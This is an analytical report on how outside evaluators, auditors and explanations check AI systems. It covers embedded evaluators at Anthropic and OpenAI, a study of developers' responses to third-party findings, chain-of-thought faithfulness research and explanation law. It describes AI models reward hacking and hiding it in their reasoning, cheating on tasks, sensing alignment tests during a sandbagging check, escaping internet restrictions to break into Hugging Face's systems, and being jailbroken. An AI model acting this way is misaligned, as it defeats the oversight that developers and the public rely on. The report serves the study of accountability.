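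The Commission could discourage this by stating that an open investigation does not justify skipping a provision. At the end of 2025, Albert wrote that the Commission had not yet formally addressed the question. It will soon matter for chatbots too, because OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor of ChatGPT's search function. If the Commission opens an investigation before the audit, that auditor may decline to examine the issues that most worry the Commission.

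## Do frontier AI developers act on outside findings?

Large platforms in Europe must reply publicly to their auditors' recommendations, but frontier AI developers usually don't have to reply publicly to the outsiders who test their models. They may still act on the findings. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors searched for public evidence that developers had acted on such findings.

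### Responses to 179 findings

The researchers gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers kept the 211 that were adverse, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

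They then looked for a response to each of the 179 findings. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation in proportion to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to document it publicly and explicitly credit the finding. Of the 179 findings, 154 (86%) had no such response.

Policymakers did slightly better than developers. The researchers documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

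Using the companies' own frameworks to select the findings was sensible, because a company can't easily dismiss a hazard that such frameworks treat as serious. It also makes the count conservative, since the frameworks have gaps and a finding about a risk they don't cover would not have qualified.

The 86% includes any problem that a company fixed quietly, or announced it had fixed without crediting whoever found it. If companies had privately fixed half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. If they had fixed none of them, the figure would be 14%. The study can't distinguish between these possibilities, and concludes only that there is little public evidence of consistent, attributable responses.

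A company may have innocent reasons for not publicly responding to a finding. It may not want to advertise how it blocked an attack, or may have already planned to retire the model. Findings from August 2026 were also only about three months old when the study came out. But the 25 documented responses may include fixes that didn't work or that the company would have made anyway. Companies like to publicise their safety work, so I doubt they hide most of their fixes, but this is a guess about their motives that the data can't confirm.

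Casper also has a stake in the debate, having co-written several proposals for giving outsiders more access to AI companies.

It can be hard to determine whether a developer acted on an outside finding. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a "universal jailbreak" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning a single attack pattern that defeated its safeguards across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes the attack as a lesson in test design and mentions no fix, though OpenAI may have reported one elsewhere. A researcher would have to search OpenAI's other publications and then decide whether, for example, a general update to the safeguards was a response to this attack.

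### What companies say outside testing has changed

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) provides the clearest example from a company. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in areas such as biology and hacking, to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the procedure in response, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

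That reply is more complete than most auditors get. But the reviewers changed a test, and OpenAI doesn't say that the new test led it to change the model or its release. The Belfer Center researchers would not count a better test as a mitigation. OpenAI says outside assessments have shaped its deployment decisions, but it doesn't name any release in its post that it delayed, restricted or cancelled because of one.

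The best-documented early example of Anthropic acting on outside findings involves its 2025 pilot risk report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed drafts of the report and asked for further evidence. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outsiders can check a company's tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. When they rerun a company's tests, they often find mistakes in the original work, biased scoring, or results that depend on small changes in wording.

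Correcting such mistakes is useful but may not lead to further change. Suppose a company's framework requires more safeguards when a model scores 60% on a test of dangerous skills. If an outsider finds a scoring error and the model's result rises from 40% to 55%, the company has a much more accurate estimate of the risk but still doesn't have to add safeguards.

Some of the most valuable findings may also never become public. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require assessors to get its written approval before publishing, and they define OpenAI's confidential information to include work assessors produced using unreleased models. If an assessor found a serious flaw and OpenAI fixed it before launch, the assessor might need permission to say so. The Belfer Center's sample of published reports could therefore omit the cases where outside testing works best. OpenAI could correct for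 this omission by publishing a list of the flaws it fixed after outside testing.

Developers also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, and found that 68% were internal. Some external evaluators received funding from the developers whose models they helped evaluate.

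### What access lets an evaluator find

In a 2025 Anthropic experiment on auditors' access, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not readily reveal. The model tried to please the automated scoring system used in its training, including by exploiting the system's flaws in ways its users would not want. Four teams that didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data discovered the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its answers, did not.

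This result fits the view that auditors need deep access, but it is weak evidence on its own. If one of the four teams was going to fail for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The fourth team also lacked both the model's internals and its training data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. The training data included documents that the researchers had written to instil the objective, and a company that gave its model a bad objective by accident would probably leave no such documents for auditors to find.

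More recent tests of commercial models show more clearly what each kind of access adds. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo led the model to believe that a high score might cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost everything correctly. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning, and in 52% of these samples it found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested. It found no such signs in the comparison samples. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to doubt the good result.

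Reading the full record of a test can also lower an estimate. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take people roughly 13 hours. When reviewers excluded the tasks on which the model had cheated, the estimate fell to about six hours. Results also depend on how much computing a model is allowed to use. The AI Security Institute found that giving models ten times as many tokens (the units of text they process) improved their performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the largest token budget.

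None of this would reveal much about how a company uses its models internally. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped the restrictions on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model before release could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

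METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that they could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In an earlier, more successful visit in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

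Access on this scale requires more than one kind of skill. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that producing evidence and judging it are separate jobs, which most proposals confuse. Somebody who is good at breaking into a monitoring system may not be the best person to decide whether the company's overall risk is acceptable. Judging the evidence will mostly involve facts the company has reported, so the assessor also needs a way to check them.

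### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call the four steps of their assurance scale AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor's conclusion rests on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
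| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out deception that would materially affect the conclusion | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company says it monitors 99% of what its internal AI agents do. At the lowest level, an auditor might test the monitor on records the company selected. At AAL-2, she might choose the records herself and ask engineers which agents the monitor doesn't cover. At AAL-4, she would have to establish that the company wasn't running agents on computers it had never mentioned.

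Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and want the conclusion to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. A company can change its models or monitoring within weeks, so a conclusion about the 99% could be out of date before the auditor publishes it.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested models remotely. As a result, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), companies largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret it. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to bring evaluators inside, which increased the evaluators' access more than their control.

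On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but that an outsider can examine this material and report a conclusion. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

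Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had no veto over METR's main conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a real concern for anyone who worries about a race.

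METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than undisclosed redactions. However, METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Readers would particularly benefit from seeing evidence this ambiguous, but they have to rely on METR's judgement instead.

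Anthropic, too, has hired a commercial evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. It acknowledges that there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, although it says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic therefore at least recognises the conflict of interest that distorted pollution audits in Gujarat.

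OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
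- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce itself wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

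| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| What can it see? | "Employee-like" access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some of the researchers | A handful of models and their reasoning, selected tests and past records |
| What can it publish? | Its conclusions, with redactions of non-public information | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | One report, with redactions and no results about internal-only models |

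Some of the smaller terms could have a large effect on what the public learns. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a month, Apollo would find it hard to use the remark, though it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish the results. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so the public could learn least about the kind of model involved in the most serious known incident.

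Transluce has some protection against quiet obstruction by OpenAI. It takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has the authority to act and will receive the full, unredacted report, but Transluce's published terms don't require it to respond to the findings.

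Charnock and colleagues propose a way to close this gap. A named senior employee would be formally responsible for the company's response, and the company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report its progress. Evaluators would stay permanently, publish at least every quarter and list the recommendations the company hadn't dealt with. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, if that failed, to a government body.

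X's replies to its European auditor suggest that companies under such a duty would reject a fair number of findings. Their refusals would still be useful, because outsiders could see which findings a company had rejected and why. Permanent evaluators could also retest each fix, and their reports would supply much of the evidence that the Belfer Center researchers looked for and couldn't find.

### Auditors that governments ask for

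Governments have begun to push AI developers toward outside audits. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply.

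The companies will choose these auditors. OpenAI has already counted its four embedded assessments toward its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If they do count, a company can satisfy the accord with evaluators it picked, on terms it negotiated.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Its frontier AI law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year for an independent audit of their compliance with the law. The law also requires them to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Because the audit checks compliance, an auditor could confirm that a company had published this description without judging whether the outside assessments were any good. The embedded evaluators, by contrast, can investigate whether the safeguards work, but no law entitles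 them to access.

### Who has to prove what

Some critics think that better access and stricter audits would not address the main problem. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators have put the burden of proof on the wrong side by letting companies carry on until somebody shows that a particular system is dangerous. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely this is and how to prevent it. The essay therefore concludes that companies should have to prove that their research won't kill everyone before they continue it.

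Who has the burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive. Suppose evaluators spend three weeks on a model and can't determine whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. With the same evidence, the company can release the model if the public has to prove it's dangerous, but must wait if the company has to prove it's safe.

The essay also argues that evaluations can prevent harm only if a law requires companies to act on bad results. Its author knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed, and the single binding action in the Belfer Center's data supports the argument. The essay adds that evaluators depend on companies for access, and insiders told its author that they couldn't criticise a company publicly without losing access. METR's new right to publish at Anthropic partly addresses this problem, though Anthropic could still decline to renew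 the arrangement.

Readers of the essay replied that relevant laws exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators had helped get such laws passed. One reader argued that existing evaluators make it easier to pass stricter laws, because a legislature only has to make voluntary testing compulsory. Illinois's audit requirement gives this argument some support. Another reader pointed out that in a country like the United States, anything is legal until lawmakers forbid it, so campaigners have to prove their case.

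That last reply confuses two burdens of proof. Campaigners have to persuade lawmakers, but the law they ask for can still put the burden on companies. In the reader's own example, American drug companies could once sell almost anything, but since 1962 they have had to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Regulators needed people who could run and judge drug trials under that rule, so skilled evaluators are useful whichever side has to prove its case. However, the reader also attributes the change to public outcry over a disaster, which is not very encouraging for anyone who hopes that evaluations alone will bring about a similar change.

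Reversing the burden of proof would also require evidence that current tests can't provide. The AI Security Institute says that its evaluations are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to declare any system "safe". If companies had to prove safety now, they probably couldn't, and frontier development would stop. The essay's author would welcome that, but a legislator who wanted to make development safer without halting it would first need to decide what evidence would be enough.

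Apollo's work at OpenAI is a small step in that direction. Apollo will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage the model to undermine its controls and that the model has not tried to do so during internal use. If Apollo can't confirm a claim, it can report the claim as unsupported without having to prove that the model is dangerous. OpenAI would still decide whether to keep using the model.

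## Do explanations show what a system actually does?

Apollo Research learned something important about GPT-5.5 by reading the model's written reasoning. Most people who oversee an AI system have less information. A loan officer or a doctor usually gets an output and, at best, a short explanation of it.

A person can act on a system's explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the output, and if it helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones. An explanation can meet one condition without the other, since a faithful explanation may be too technical to help and a false one may happen to point towards the right decision.

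### Two explanations of one refusal

A common type of explanation, called feature attribution, gives each piece of information the model used a number for how far it raised or lowered the result. One of the best-known tools for this, SHAP, uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

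Here *n* is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out *i*. v(S) is the model's score when the features in S have the applicant's values and all the others have baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the change in the score when the applicant's value of *i* replaces the baseline value. This change can depend on which other features already have her values, so the formula averages it over every possible order of switching the features.

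Suppose a bank's model gives one point for every £1,000 of income. It subtracts 10 points for each missed payment, or 20 if the applicant earns less than £30,000. A woman who earns £28,000 and has missed one payment scores 8, and the bank refuses her a loan. With two features there are only two orders, so the Shapley value of her income is:

½ × [v(income) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(missed payment)]

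One explainer uses a baseline of the bank's typical customer, who earns £50,000 and has missed no payments. Another uses the typical applicant for this kind of loan, who earns £32,000 and has also missed no payments.

| | Baseline: typical customer | Baseline: typical applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither of her values | 50 | 32 |
| Score with her income only | 28 | 28 |
| Score with her missed payment only | 40 | 22 |
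| Score with both | 8 | 8 |
| **Shapley value of income** | −27 | −9 |
| **Shapley value of missed payment** | −15 | −15 |

With the first baseline, for example, the Shapley value for income is ½ × (28 − 50) + ½ × (8 − 40) = −27. In each column, the two Shapley values add up to her score minus the baseline score.

The first explainer would give the applicant's income as the main reason for the refusal, and the second would give the missed payment. Both are correct, but the first explains why she scored lower than the bank's typical customer, while the second explains why she scored lower than other people who want this loan. If her letter doesn't state the baseline, she can't tell which comparison it uses. She might be able to prove that the missed payment was a clerical error, but she may not bother if the letter gives her income as the main reason.

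### When the explainer has something to lose

The bank also chooses the baseline, and it may prefer one answer to the other. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this makes after-the-fact explanations of complex models unsuitable whenever the explainer and recipient have opposing interests.

Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation they can get. A bank that has refused a customer expects her to use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to give her one she can't contest. It has many to choose from, because the explanation depends on the tool, the tool's settings, the comparison data and the exact model the bank trained. A complex model generally has no single true reason for its decision, so no one can check these choices against it. The bank can therefore pick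 the explanation that suits it without saying anything false, and an examiner would struggle to show that it chose wrongly.

Bordt and colleagues compared explanations on standard datasets. Four tools explained the same prediction by the same model, and they disagreed about which features mattered most. Two models of diabetes agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even when the predictions matched. Most worryingly, the explanations of a model that classified breast tumours with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of a model trained on random labels, which had nothing real to learn. These examples show that ordinary tools can produce these results, but not how often they do. Researchers have also shown that companies can deliberately manipulate such explanations.

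A regulator might respond by sending an examiner to check the explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that the examiner would need to be able to send inputs to the model and see its decisions, and that with this access she should ignore the explanations and test the model directly. For example, she could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

This is convincing for examiners but less so for the applicant, who can't query the model. Even a self-serving explanation might show the applicant that the bank has the wrong income on file. A regulator could also make explanations easier to compare by prescribing the tool and the baseline, although the bank would still choose the model. Bordt and colleagues expect that models simple enough for people to read directly would be harder to abuse, but they knew of no research that had tested this between parties with opposed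 interests.

### "You commented on similar videos"

Some explanations are false. TikTok tells users why it recommended a particular video, and Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked these reasons using automated accounts whose whole history they knew. TikTok gave one account the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended, even though the account had never commented on anything. The explanations also always included generic reasons, such as the video being popular in the user's country.

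The statement about comments was false under any baseline, and the researchers could show this without seeing TikTok's code. But their method can't confirm that an explanation is faithful. If the account had commented on similar videos, the label would have looked correct even if comments had no effect on the recommendations. TikTok may have changed its labels since the study. An auditor who relied on such labels would be checking a platform against its own inaccurate description of itself, which Solarova and colleagues call circular validation.

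### Reasoning that language models write out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to explain directly how they reached the answer. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

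In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what influenced its answer. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time and of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. They also trained a model on tasks where it could earn rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model learned to do so in more than 99% of cases, but in most settings the flaw appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

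In the same year, James Chua and Owain Evans reported a higher rate for DeepSeek R1, which acknowledged the hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that Chua and Evans tested only hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people. Since the same model scored 39% in one study and 59% in another, the rate clearly depends on the test, and neither figure should be taken as the model's general level of honesty. Newer models have replaced all of these, and their rates may be better or worse.

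Researchers can also alter a model's reasoning to see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* describes experiments that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after most of the reasoning is removed, the reasoning probably did little to produce it.

Mentioning a hint is also a fairly weak test, because a model could acknowledge the professor's remark and leave out something that mattered more. Research summarised in *Lie to Me* found that models could seem faithful and still be hard to monitor because their reasoning omitted important factors, and that this varied sharply between model families. Ordinary users face a further problem because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show them a summary of the reasoning instead of the original.

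Written reasoning is therefore better evidence that something is wrong than that everything is fine. Apollo's discovery that GPT-5.5 often suspected it was being tested was useful even if the reasoning left out a great deal. But if a model takes improper hints in 100 answers and mentions them in only 25, a reviewer who reads all the reasoning carefully will still clear the other 75.

### Accuracy and error-catching

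Even a faithful explanation may not improve the overseer's decisions. Most experiments on this measure how many decisions people get right overall, which can hide a drop in the number of errors they catch. Suppose a reviewer, who may be employed only to catch errors, checks 100 outputs. Without explanations, she accepts 80 of the 90 right ones and rejects 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 85 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 88 of the right ones but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones. Her correct decisions rise to 90, but she catches fewer than half as many errors as before.

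*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people using AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. An effect of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73%, and people using the AI 69%.

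These averages were almost the same with and without explanations. People's gain over working alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without, and the shortfall against the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. These figures compare different experiments, so explanations might have helped in some and harmed in others.

The same researchers have since built a version that AI agents keep up to date, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). By October 2026 it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, and the overall pattern was similar. This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have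 differed in other ways. The finding also doesn't show that people caught more errors, because if an AI is better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy.

### Recent trials

Several experiments from 2026 report separately how people responded to right and wrong advice. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and maths problems that few of them could solve, taken from an Indian entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups.

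| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments made people accept answers whether or not they were right. Their own figures don't support this for the full reasoning, since people accepted wrong answers about as often with it as without it. They also conclude that showing arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The idea is promising, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the fall in the share accepted, from 54% to 47%, could easily be due to chance.

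Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. But the one-sided argument could not have shown how the AI reached its answer, because a different model wrote it afterwards with instructions to defend that answer. A company that chose its explanations by asking users which they liked might well choose the one-sided argument too.

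*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions without making them more discerning or improving their average accuracy. People who saw only the predictions were already fairly good at relying on them more when the predictions were right.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations made people's decisions more accurate, apparently because people followed the advice more often in general, not because they got better at spotting when it was wrong. Some participants could also see whether the AI's assessment of the photographs agreed with its assessment of the car's specifications. They followed the advice more often when they saw that the two agreed, although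 the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Seeing the two disagree made no difference.

The most encouraging headline result comes from medicine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

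However, asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed its diagnoses. It got 80% of the cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without, so some radiologists had better advice. The step-by-step group still did better after a statistical adjustment for this. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every group, they found no significant effect.

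The radiologists' responses to bad advice are more relevant to oversight. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the brief output, so the reasoning had no visible effect on how many of these errors they caught. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, seems to have been worse. Radiologists who saw it followed the AI's wrong first choice 80% of the time in such cases.

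### Where explanations helped

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both a failure and a large success. The researchers first gave 27 people visual puzzles in three stages. Participants got 37.0% right on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, which raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

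The researchers then gave 80 other people logic questions from the US law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on 60% of them. People who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5% right, while those who also saw its explanations got 72.5% right. When the AI was wrong, the group with explanations found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the group without them. Overseers need this kind of improvement, though people with explanations still failed to correct more than half of the errors. Each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports identical test statistics for accuracy and error recovery, which looks like a copying mistake, so the error-recovery result needs confirming.

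One plausible reason for the difference is that people can check a verbal argument against the question in front of them more easily than they can check a written description of a visual pattern. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites an earlier argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely help people outperform the AI because they seldom let people verify the answer. This would also fit the results from the Indian exam, where most participants couldn't check the reasoning. But it can't be the only reason, because explanations written by human experts helped much less with the law-school questions.

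*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people the documents behind an AI's answers. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in this setting, and participants often used the documents to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

Developers who are debugging a model are in an even better position. In a 2016 experiment, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 of them trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each photograph had driven the predictions, only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow as a possible factor. This flaw was unusually easy to see, and a developer might not recognise a subtler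 one.

A developer also has no reason to fool herself, so the problem of opposed interests does not arise. She can treat the explanation as a guess and test it, for instance by pasting a husky onto a snowy background and running the model again. The test takes only a few minutes, and if it confirms the guess, she can retrain the model.

When a benefits agency's fraud model flags a claim for "irregular income", a caseworker can check that the claimant's income varies, but not whether varying income is a good sign of fraud, which is where the model goes wrong. Even though the explanation is faithful to the model, it might make her more confident in a mistaken suspicion. To catch the error, she would need to know how many people flagged for the same reason turned out to be innocent.

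## Can people use an explanation to change a decision?

Unlike the caseworker, the claimant whose payment the agency suspended has to persuade somebody that the decision was wrong, or work out what to do differently next time. Laws in Europe and the United States entitle many people to reasons for such decisions, but the laws differ on whether anyone must then review the decision.

### A €10 phone contract

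An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that rating, it said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested her credit was very good. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had not explained itself properly. The agency sent nothing more, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided she had been told enough.

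The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no such right.

The company must now describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. The court suggested that telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

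This right only obliges the company to inform her. The nearest thing to a duty to reconsider is in Article 22 of the GDPR, which lets her give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The CJEU said the main purpose of the explanation is to help people use those rights. But Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and it doesn't require the human to change the decision. If a national law authorises the automated decision, that law has to provide its own safeguards.

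A lender can't avoid Article 22 just by buying its scores from another company. In an earlier case, the court held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a human makes using an AI system's output. It applies to most of the systems on the Act's high-risk list, which includes credit scoring and recruitment. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't require the organisation to reconsider the decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

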